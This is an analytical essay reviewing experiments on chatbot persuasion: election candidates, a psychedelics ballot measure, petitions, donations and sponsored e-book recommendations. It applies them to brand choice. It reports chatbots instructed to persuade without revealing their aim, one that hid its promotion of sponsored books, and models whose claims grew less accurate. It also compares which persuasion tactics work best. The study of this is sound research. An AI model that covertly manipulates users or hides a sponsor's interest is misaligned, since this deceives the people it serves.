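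If Ehrenberg is right, we should expect a small advertising elasticity, because advertising serves to keep existing buyers and extra advertising brings in few new ones. A company would notice the value of its advertising only after it stopped advertising. Someone who thinks advertising works by persuasion can reply that a method that hardly changes sales is bad at persuading.

The figures for competitors fit Ehrenberg's view slightly better. If advertising mainly won customers from other brands, a brand's sales should usually fall when its main competitor advertises more. Shapiro and colleagues found a median effect of almost zero, with significant increases for about 10% of brands and significant decreases for about another 10%. This is weak evidence, because a competitor's advertisements may take some customers away while reminding others to buy that kind of product, and the two effects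 could cancel out.

The data also don't show what happens when a brand stops advertising for years. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the brands earned more with the advertising they ran than they would have with none. But for 58% of the brands, the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether advertising was profitable.

If Ehrenberg was right, most television advertising doesn't try to talk people out of their usual brand, so it reveals little about how they respond when someone does try. A chatbot is trying to do this when it compares a customer's usual toothpaste with another brand.

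### Brands the shopper does not know

Shapiro and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new products. The yogurt advertisements described earlier, for instance, worked mainly on people new to the brand. This may be because, as Osborne's estimates suggest, people are unsure whether they will like a new product until they buy it and try it.

Shoppers save effort on such purchases with simple rules, like buying the brand whose name they recognise. According to *An Examination of Consumer Decision Making for a Common Repeat Purchase Product*, people have little motivation to deliberate in the shop when a product is unimportant and they buy it often.

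Baker, Hutchinson and colleagues point out in *Brand Familiarity and Advertising* that sales figures can't show how powerful that rule is, because buying a brand also makes people more aware of it. Hoyer and Brown (1990) therefore tested the rule in a controlled experiment, reported in *Effects of Brand Awareness on Choice for a Common, Repeat-Purchase Product*. Some participants chose among brands that included one they knew, and others among brands they had never heard of.

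In a test with peanut butter, people who knew a brand mostly relied on its name, while those who didn't sampled more of the products and ended up with the high-quality one significantly more often. Decision Science News' *Recognition can be stronger than perception* gives some of the figures. When the better peanut butter carried an unknown label, only 20% of people chose it, while 73% preferred the worse one under a familiar label. In another test, three jars held the same peanut butter, and 75% of people chose the one with the familiar name, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

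The experiment supports the idea that people without a familiar option are open to influence, since tasting affected their choice. It also shows how hard it can be for an unknown brand to compete with a known one. If tasting the better product didn't overcome a familiar label, a chatbot's description of it might not either. It is easier for a chatbot to influence a choice among unknown gadgets than to persuade someone to buy an unknown peanut butter when they can see a famous brand beside it.

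### A chatbot at the moment of choice

The small effects of television advertising don't rule out larger effects from a chatbot. The median brand in the television study bought enough airtime for the average household to see an advertisement about once every three weeks. Doubling the airtime would add one more viewing every three weeks, perhaps days before anyone goes shopping. Someone who asks a chatbot which toothpaste to buy gets its advice just before choosing and can ask it about price or sensitive teeth.

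The elasticities also measure the effect of a little more advertising for brands that already advertise heavily, not the effect of giving a shopper a recommendation versus none. Shapiro and colleagues leave open the possibility that advertising with different content or better targeting could be profitable.

Good timing may not be enough, though. They also point to research that found digital advertising ineffective, including a large field experiment on paid search advertisements, which people see while already looking for something. Unlike a search advertisement, a chatbot's recommendation can be the answer the person asked for. Some shoppers may even adopt a new simple rule of buying whatever the chatbot suggests.

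Shoppers who are happy with their usual toothpaste may never ask a chatbot which one to buy, so those who do ask are probably easier to influence. Suppose one toothpaste purchase in twenty follows a question to a chatbot, and the chatbot changes a fifth of those purchases. The conversations would be highly persuasive, but only 1% of all toothpaste purchases would change. An experiment that assigns everyone to talk to a chatbot measures how persuasive the conversations are, but not what share of all purchases they change.

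Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which a chatbot tries to move buyers off a brand they regularly buy. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues promoted books, which participants did not buy week after week, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot can do this. A direct test would recruit people whose purchase records show a usual brand, randomly assign some of them to a chatbot that promotes a rival, and let participants spend real money. It would also need to record their next few purchases, because the hurricane households switched brands readily when they had to and then quickly returned to their usual ones.

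## Presidential candidates and a ballot measure: entrenched and weaker political views

Researchers have tested chatbots on people who already had a favourite in politics, but not in grocery shopping. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before three national elections and another on a state ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, a subject on which many people probably had weaker views. The effect was larger for the ballot measure, as we would expect if weak preferences are easier to change. But the ballot measure differed from the elections in several other ways.

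### Candidates in three countries

The American experiment ran in the months before the 2024 presidential election with 2,306 participants. They rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and named either the policy or the personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump.

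The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on the scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters towards Trump by a smaller amount. Across all participants, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 2.9 points apart from those who talked to the pro-Trump one. Conversations about policy produced a gap about twice as large as conversations about personal qualities did.

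The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 people before Canada's federal election and 2,118 before Poland's presidential election, both in 2025. With the standard instructions, the two groups ended up about 10 points apart in both countries. Each chatbot moved people about 5 points from where they started.

These are shifts on a rating scale. The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, so we can calculate persuasion rates. The table compares people who talked to a chatbot supporting a candidate with people who talked to one supporting the rival, adjusting for how they had planned to vote.

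| Candidate | Vote share after the rival's chatbot | Vote share after the candidate's own chatbot | Gain | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 48.5% | 51.6% | 3.1 pp | 6% |
| Trump (US) | 38.8% | 41.0% | 2.2 pp | 4% |
| Carney (Canada) | 44.9% | 53.4% | 8.4 pp | 15% |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 26.0% | 35.8% | 9.8 pp | 13% |
| Trzaskowski (Poland, first round) | 30.5% | 40.0% | 9.5 pp | 14% |
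| Nawrocki (Poland, first round) | 13.4% | 19.6% | 6.3 pp | 7% |
| Trzaskowski (Poland, runoff) | 46.0% | 57.3% | 11.4 pp | 21% |
| Nawrocki (Poland, runoff) | 27.3% | 40.5% | 13.3 pp | 18% |

These rates would be lower if measured against a neutral conversation, because the rival's chatbot was winning votes too. Compared with participants' own earlier answers, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her share by 2.1 points, a persuasion rate of about 4%. The extra clothing catalogues described earlier had about the same rate, although the catalogue customers spent real money and the voters only answered a question.

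In the Polish results, the size of the effect depended on how many candidates participants could choose from. About half the participants chose neither of the two main candidates in the first round, so a chatbot could change which of the two they preferred without changing their vote. When participants could choose only between those two, the effect was 1.2 times as large for Trzaskowski and 2.1 times as large for Nawrocki. Similarly, convincing a shopper that one toothpaste is better than another doesn't lead to a sale of either if the shopper buys a third.

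Some of the American effect may also have come from supporters who were not certain to vote. The chatbots were told to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the opponent's supporters from voting. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, but discouraging opponents had no significant effect. Encouraging supporters to vote is more like reminding customers to buy a brand they already like than winning customers from a competitor.

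### Removing facts, and what lasted

In Canada and Poland, some chatbots had instructions not to use facts or evidence. With these chatbots, the gap between the two groups' ratings was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. The pro-Poilievre chatbot's effect on his vote share, compared with people's earlier answers, was 2.5 percentage points without facts instead of 7.2. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot without facts had no significant effect overall and lowered his own supporters' ratings of him by 3.3 points.

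The experiment shows that a chatbot persuades less without factual argument, but not how much of the loss comes from the facts themselves, because the instructions also prohibited reasoning and critical thinking. The chatbots mostly told stories instead. One referee called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing", according to the published reviews and replies for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). British experiments have since looked at the density of facts more directly.

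In Poland, chatbots were about as persuasive as the standard version when they used broadly appealing arguments instead of personalised ones, or when they received no advice on how to persuade. If the same were true of shopping, a company would gain more by giving its chatbot good information about the product than about the customer.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports no association between how accurate a conversation was and how much it persuaded. The pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris one and was no more effective. The study did not randomize accuracy, so these results can't show whether false claims would work better or worse than true ones.

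In the American study, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. They estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, based on whether the people whose ratings had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point. A simpler comparison of the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up gave a similar figure, 26% of the original effect, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the effect lasted is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it occurred.

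### The psychedelics ballot measure

In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with 501 people on Massachusetts Question 4, which proposed to legalise and regulate some psychedelic substances. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100. Some strong opponents then talked to a chatbot that argued for the measure, and some strong supporters talked to one that argued against it. The other strong opponents and supporters were in control groups. Participants without strong views talked to a chatbot that argued for one side or the other.

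| Starting view | People | Comparison | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 99 | Chatbot arguing for the measure, against control | +14.8 points |
| In between | 193 | Chatbot arguing for the measure, against one opposing it | +22.7 points |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | Chatbot arguing against the measure, against control | −5.6 points |

The middle group's 22.7-point difference on the ballot measure was nearly eight times the 2.9 points that separated the two groups in the presidential experiment. Both figures compare chatbots on opposite sides. There are no persuasion rates for the ballot measure because these results are all ratings.

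The table's 22.7 points for people with moderate views is the combined effect of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14.8 points for strong opponents. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people with moderate views by about 11 points. That is less than 14.8, but the estimate for strong opponents is imprecise, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 24 points, so the two groups may have moved equally far. The average effect for everyone who started with a strong view was about 8.5 points, which is somewhat below 11, but this gap is small compared with the one between the psychedelics and presidential results.

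### Do weaker views move more?

The ballot measure result fits the idea that weaker views are easier to change, but it is poor evidence for it. Lin and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign how strongly people held their opinions. The two experiments also differed in their samples, timing and questions. Participants in the presidential experiment placed themselves between two candidates, while those in Massachusetts rated a single proposal.

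People can also give an extreme rating without holding a strong attitude in the psychological sense. Someone who has never thought much about psychedelics can answer 0 to a question about them, and may have no reply when a chatbot offers evidence from medical research. A Trump supporter who gives Harris a 0 has probably already heard most of the arguments for her. This difference could explain why strong opponents of the measure moved so far, but not why strong supporters moved only 5.6 points, close to the 3.9 points for likely Trump voters.

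In their replies to the referees, the researchers suggest that further facts had little effect because Americans had already received so much information about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. If so, people's views of a famous brand could be almost as hard to change as their views of Trump, even though few would be upset to learn that a rival product was better. If loyalty protected voters from persuasion instead, nearly all brands should be easier targets than presidential candidates.

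Canadians and Poles were also choosing national leaders, and many had party loyalties, yet the effects on them were more than three times as large as in the United States. If attitudes to candidates were generally entrenched, these effects should have been small too.

One defence, which has some evidence behind it, is that Canadian and Polish preferences were weaker than American ones. The statistical models, which relied mainly on people's starting ratings, accounted for 94% of the variation in final ratings in the United States but only 79% in Canada and Poland. American ratings were also more spread out towards the two ends of the scale. But the countries also have different parties, candidates and media, so comparing them can't show that the strength of people's preferences caused the difference.

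Across the American, Canadian and Polish experiments, people who were more involved in politics tended to change their views less. This is consistent with the razor experiment, because the involved students there had no existing opinion to defend. Involvement in shopping could make people harder to persuade, as with a coffee enthusiast who has a favourite roast, or easier, as with someone buying a first coffee machine.

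In the simple choice model from earlier, the push needed to produce the 3.1-point gain for Harris depends on how strongly the American voters already favored one candidate. If all of them were indifferent, a push of about 0.12 on the model's scale would be enough. If half were firmly for her and half firmly against (at +4 and −4), it would take a push of about 1.35. The weaker push would raise an indifferent shopper's chance of buying from 50% to 53%, and the stronger one would raise it to 79%. A small effect on a presidential vote is therefore compatible with either a small or a very large effect on a purchase.

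This again assumes that the shopper receives the same push as the voter. Like the razor experiment, a direct test of the effect of preference strength could use something invented. Researchers could randomly give some participants weeks of favourable experience with a made-up brand, then have the same chatbot argue against it with all participants.

### Campaign effects before chatbots

Before chatbots, political scientists had mostly concluded that campaigns change few minds. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had close to zero effect, on average, on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found that political advertisements had small effects across contexts, messages and audiences.

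A 10-point gap from one short conversation is large compared with this record. But the field experiments measured the effect of campaigns contacting people in ordinary life, often while other messages competed for their attention. Lin and colleagues paid people to take part in a survey and asked for their views as soon as the conversation ended. Those conditions, rather than the chatbot, may explain some of the difference.

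*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos under the same conditions. In the first experiment, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a video of a teacher arguing for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or discussed the subject with a chatbot. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college aid by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects had fallen to 0.21 and 0.20.

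A second experiment, with 5,267 people, used real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds and added transgender rights and the minimum wage as topics. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale. People who pay attention to a good case may be fairly easy to persuade, whatever form it takes, so the larger effects in Lin and colleagues' experiments may not mean that conversation is more persuasive than advertising.

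### The cost of getting attention

Outside a survey, a campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost per person persuaded by dividing the price of each conversation by the share of people who stay persuaded for at least a month, which they assumed to be 5%.

The researchers tried three ways of recruiting people. Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model, or $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to chat reduced this to $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded voter. On Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, a conversation would cost about $2.39, or $48 per persuaded voter. The researchers estimated that conventional video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter.

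The comparison favours chatbots mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, but made no such reduction for chatbots. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked, whose median answer was 14%. At the median, an advertisement that costs about 5 cents per viewing would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their effect while conversations keep all of it.

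Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer on Meta, only 73, or fewer than 1 in 100, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues also found that conversations on Prolific differed from those on Meta in ways that suggest the Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage.

The political cost estimates are a poor guide to selling through an assistant that shoppers ask for recommendations, and probably make it look much harder than it is. At those prices, a chatbot would be too expensive a way to sell toothpaste, because a manufacturer that earns $1.50 on each tube would have to sell 32 extra tubes to recover $48. But these shoppers start the conversation themselves, without any payment.

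### When the chatbot seems biased

People may also resist a chatbot if they think it is politically biased. The 2026 study *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this with common misconceptions about economics. Some participants first received information suggesting that ChatGPT had a partisan bias. All participants then had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. ChatGPT had the same basic instructions for everyone, but it was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased.

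Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, according to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, although a press summary by Nature Asia (2025) describes participants as aware that it would try to persuade them. Even if they realised this during the conversation, the AI did not carry a party's name. This may limit how far the results apply to real campaigns, since a chatbot that openly belonged to the Harris campaign might have moved Trump voters by less than 3.9 points.

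Knowing that the speaker is an AI seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot present itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and its effect was the same in both groups.

Shoppers might discount advice from a chatbot they believe is working for a seller, just as voters might discount a partisan chatbot's arguments, so it matters whether a chatbot discloses that a product is sponsored. But the reaction could be weaker in shopping. A voter may see a chatbot that favours the other party as an opponent, whereas shoppers often take advice from salespeople they know want to sell them something. If shoppers also have no favourite brand, even advice they don't fully trust could decide the purchase.

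## Petitions and donations in Britain: attitudes and actions

Lin and colleagues asked voters what they thought and how they would vote, but did not ask them to act on their views. Researchers in Britain have since given people a chance to sign a real petition or donate real money straight after talking to a chatbot.

That work followed a study of attitudes, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with UK adults. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but only 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

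### Conversations and static messages

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model raised it by 2.9 points more. For the newer GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and a conversation raised it by 3.6 points more. The researchers reported that conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1.

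This conflicts with the American experiments by Argyle and colleagues, which found no clear advantage for conversation. The number of facts may explain the difference. All the American methods used similar main arguments, whereas a seven-turn British conversation probably had room for many more facts than a 200-word message.

The British researchers also asked people for their views again a month later.

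| GPT-4o's method | Effect immediately | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| Static message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 50% |

In a second set of conversations with GPT-4o, 42% of the effect remained, but the extra persuasion from conversation had almost disappeared. A campaign that reaches voters a month before an election might therefore do just as well with a short message, while a company whose customer is about to choose would still benefit from the larger immediate effect.

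### The number of facts

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how the models argued. They instructed some models to tell stories, some to appeal to the listener's moral values, some to draw out the listener's views before arguing, and some to provide plenty of facts and evidence. The models instructed to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and drawing out the listener's views first were both less persuasive than that basic instruction.

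Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and the size of the effect was 0.77, though the uncertainty range was 0.09 to 0.99. Tailoring the argument to the listener added only about 0.4 points, which fits the Polish result that personalised arguments worked no better than general ones.

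Telling a chatbot to use facts changes more than the number of facts it gives, so this correlation can't prove that the facts persuaded people. A later experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* came closer to a direct test by making some chatbots write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as a human typist would. These chatbots made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and were 4.2 points less persuasive. Participants also found them less enjoyable and less understanding, but the largest falls were in how strong the arguments seemed and how much people felt they had learned.

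It is less clear why many facts persuade. People might weigh each fact, or they might treat the length of the list as a cue. If they treat it as a cue, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the effect will fade quickly. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, 14% of the chatbots' effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This is slight evidence against the cue explanation, but both remaining effects were small, and the human one was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

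A chatbot's claims do not have to be true to persuade. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was more persuasive when instructed to use facts, even though only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive. This suggests that falsehoods are a by-product of making many claims and don't add persuasive power. The test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

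### Signing real petitions

If people act on their opinions, a chatbot that supplies many facts should also be good at getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, the first in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. They assigned each participant one of eight petitions that British organisations were running at the time, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the suffering of mother pigs.

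Participants in the treatment groups talked to one of several leading models, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

To sign, people then had to open a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and submit the form. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. They also measured several actions involving money.

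| Action | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Choosing the petition's organisation over another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of a cash bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 pp | Not part of the experiment |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not part of the experiment |

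The result for clicks depended heavily on a petition about child poverty and was no longer statistically significant without it. The other effects were fairly consistent across petitions.

Since a persuasion rate can't be lower than the gain, the rates for signing are at least 12.8% and 19.7%. If 30% of people would have signed without persuasion, the rates would be 18% and 28%. If half would have signed, they would be 26% and 39%. Even the minimums are similar to many of the rates in Canada and Poland, where voters only had to state an intention.

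Better instructions don't fully explain the larger effect in the second experiment. In both experiments, the researchers used the same instructions to tell the models to provide facts about the issue, and these raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. The second experiment used newer models and replaced two of the petitions, and either change could have contributed.

### Keeping a charity or switching

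The closest parallel to choosing a brand came at the end of the first experiment. Participants could leave the money they had raised with the organisation behind their petition, or move it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation.

As in a choice between two toothpastes, one side gains what the other loses. Price plays no part because moving the money costs the participant nothing. In the simple choice model from earlier, a rise of 11.3 points requires a push of at least 0.45, no matter how many people would have stayed anyway. A push of 0.45 would raise an indifferent shopper's chance of choosing a product from 50% to 61%.

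But the chatbot was helping the organisation keep money it already had, like a brand trying to keep its customers. A company that wants to win customers from a rival has to persuade them to switch. The participants had also known about the assignment for only a few minutes, so they had not formed a habit, unlike a household that has bought the same margarine for years.

The result may understate in one respect what a chatbot could do, because the models were instructed to win a signature and any effect on the choice between charities was incidental. A chatbot instructed to compare the organisation with GiveWell might have kept more of the money for the organisation.

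In the second experiment, participants decided whether 25 pence should go to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither. The effect on donations was 6.1 points, about half as large as in the first experiment, even though the effect on signing had grown. The donation questions were different, so we can't compare the two figures directly. Still, a chatbot that is good at getting signatures may be only moderately good at getting people to choose one recipient over another, and most purchases are choices between alternatives.

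### Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on signing

Participants also rated the petition and its organisation on a seven-point scale. On average, the conversations raised these ratings as well as the number of signatures. To find out whether the two effects were correlated, Hackenburg and colleagues compared versions of the chatbot. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three types of instructions, and the second had eight, each with a different persuasion strategy.

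The versions that changed attitudes most did not also win the most signatures, although they should have if attitudes led to action. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The clearest example is giving facts about the issue. As in the earlier study, this was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of all eight strategies. Planning when and how to sign raised it by 21.2 points, and getting the participant to agree to one small commitment after another raised it by 20.6 points. The most successful version, in which the AI could combine any of the strategies, raised signing by 23.7 points.

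In both experiments, the versions that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. But the correlations between reported learning and signing petitions were −0.15 and −0.16, and neither was statistically significant.

Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. Someone opposed to banning facial recognition might become less opposed after hearing the evidence but still not want to sign. A person who has always disliked the technology may sign when a chatbot asks, even without learning anything new. Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation.

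Supporters' ratings have less room to rise, but the researchers checked whether this explained the difference and concluded that it did not.

### How strong is the evidence?

These correlations are very imprecise because they are based on only 15 versions of a chatbot in the first experiment and 8 in the second. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and 0.5 in the first experiment and between about −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. A moderate relationship between attitudes and signing is therefore possible in both experiments, and a strong one is possible in the second, so the results don't show that the two are unrelated.

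The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while the best strategy's effect on support for the petition was more than ten times the worst's. With about 1,000 people per strategy, a difference in signing between two strategies could be off by up to about 4 points in either direction. The combined strategy almost certainly produced more signatures than the facts strategy, but the order of the strategies between them is largely uncertain. With differences this small, chance can easily hide a real correlation between effects on support and effects on signing.

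However, the same 15 and 8 versions were enough to reveal the strong link between learning and attitudes. If signing had followed attitudes as closely as attitudes followed learning, at least the first experiment should have detected it. The researchers also found the pattern while exploring data from the first experiment, then committed to testing it in the second before collecting the new data.

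Signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid for their time. They may have signed partly to please the researchers, though most people would not give a campaign their real name and email address just to be polite. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to more demanding actions, and that people outside a paid survey may not talk to a persuasive chatbot for as long.

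The version of the chatbot that changes attitudes most may not be the one that persuades the most people to sign. But the conversations affected both attitudes and signing on average, so the results don't show that a chatbot can change behaviour without affecting opinions. A survey of attitudes could badly mislead a firm choosing between two scripts, but it would correctly show that talking to people has some effect.

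### Chatbots against professional fundraisers

One ranking held for actions as well as attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that chatbots changed political attitudes more than every group of people recruited for its experiments. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved attitudes by 8.3 points after researching the issues, and the chatbots moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the help of the chatbot that had beaten them did not eliminate the difference.

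The researchers then tested donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject. No participant knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest.

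| Conversation partner | People | Extra donation per person, compared with control | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 pence |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 pence |

The chatbot raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers, although the canvassers' figure is too uncertain for the ratio to be precise. The canvassers had to type every message without pasting in prepared text, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done in person.

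A salesperson can get more people to buy or get buyers to spend more. Compared with the canvassers, the chatbot did both with donations. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. The second figure is harder to interpret because the chatbot persuaded more people to give, so its donors may have been a different mix of people.

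These effects are average amounts of money, so they can't be converted into persuasion rates. In the petition study, participants gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus, less than a quarter of the 21.3% here. The chatbots in that study asked for a signature, while Claude asked for the donation itself. The charity, the models and the size of the bonus also differed, but a chatbot probably has more effect on an action when it asks for that action directly.

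Claude also relied on facts, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the petition results. Its instructions were to explain what a donation to Save the Children achieves, whereas the facts that did badly with petitions were about the issue in general. A toothpaste company's equivalent would be to explain what its toothpaste does for sensitive teeth rather than how common sensitive teeth are. The donation experiment used only one strategy, so it can't show that facts about what a donation achieves were the reason for Claude's success.

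About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the second donation. Similarly, households that bought unfamiliar water during a hurricane showed little lasting change in what they bought once their usual brand came back.

### From signatures to purchases

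In the second petition experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, a small shift by the usual standards, while signing rose by nearly 20 percentage points. Signing a petition is most like making a purchase that someone already approves of but has not made. Many people think an electric toothbrush would be good for their teeth but don't own one. A chatbot could sell them one without changing their opinion, by asking and making the purchase easy. Attitude surveys would understate the chatbot's influence because buyers' attitudes would barely change.

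People who ask a chatbot which toothpaste to buy have already decided to buy toothpaste, so a slight preference for one brand is enough to settle their choice. Opinions should therefore predict actions better than they do for petitions, so facts, which mainly changed opinions in Britain, might matter more for purchases.

The British evidence gives this argument little support so far. Hackenburg and colleagues found no advantage for facts on the actions they measured, including the choice between two charities. But their chatbots did not compare the charities. Facts that distinguish two similar products, such as price, could affect shoppers more than general facts about nuclear war affect donors choosing a charity.

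The finding about supporters is also hard to apply to toothpaste. The chatbot gained petition signatures mainly from people who already agreed, but most shoppers are neither for nor against an unfamiliar toothpaste. Having no objections may make them easy to persuade, or they may be hard to mobilise because they aren't enthusiastic. An experiment on petitions doesn't show which.

People can sign more than one petition, but someone buying toothpaste usually chooses a single brand. The petition chatbots also had no opponent, whereas a sales chatbot's customer can see rival brands, their prices and their reviews. For both reasons, the effect on signing could overstate how much a chatbot would change brand choice. The smaller effects on the choice between charities also suggest this.

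Money is another difference. Participants donated from a bonus they had just received, which they may have given up more easily than their wages. Shoppers spend their own money, but they get a product for it and may have been planning to buy something similar anyway. For a cheap purchase, those two facts probably matter more than whether the money came from a bonus or wages.

A company that chose its sales script from political attitude tests would probably choose the one with the most facts. For petitions, that script would have done 7.5 percentage points worse than the best strategy, but 16 points better than not trying to persuade anyone. Experiments on shopping would have to test whether sales techniques differ more than this when people choose a product.

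## Choosing an e-book: a chatbot that promotes sponsored products

Salvi and colleagues tested how much a chatbot can influence which product people choose. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose an e-book from an online catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot, which often had instructions to promote particular books.

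### How the experiment worked

The catalogue held 5,495 books from two lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. Kindle prices ran from $2.99 to $10, with an average of $7.40, but participants did not have to pay. They expected to receive the book they chose for free. (After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver e-books and paid people the book's price instead. Nobody knew this during the experiment, so it could not have affected anyone's choice.)

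In the chat versions, each catalogue search returned the five books that best matched the request, and the software randomly picked one as the sponsored product. The search page listed ten books at a time, two of them sponsored. Real advertisers would try to match their products to the customer, which might make promotion more effective. Random sponsorship makes the results easier to interpret, because people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect.

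The researchers compared five ways of promoting the sponsored books:

- a search page with the sponsored books, unmarked, at the top of each page
- a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book
- a persuasive chatbot with a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books, and a warning beforehand that it would promote some products
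- a persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide that it was promoting anything

About 400 people used each version. Everyone in the chat groups talked to one of five leading models, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

### How many people chose a sponsored book

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Gain over search | Persuasion rate against search |
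|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | – | – |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 4.4 pp | 6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 38.8 pp | 50% |
| Persuasive chatbot with label and warning | 55.5% | 33.1 pp | 43% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 18.3 pp | 24% |

On the search page, 77.6% of people chose a book without a sponsor. The persuasive chatbot raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points, so its persuasion rate is 38.8 / 77.6, or 50%. The highest rate in Lin and colleagues' election experiments was 21%, in the Polish runoff, and that figure compares two chatbots arguing for opposite sides.

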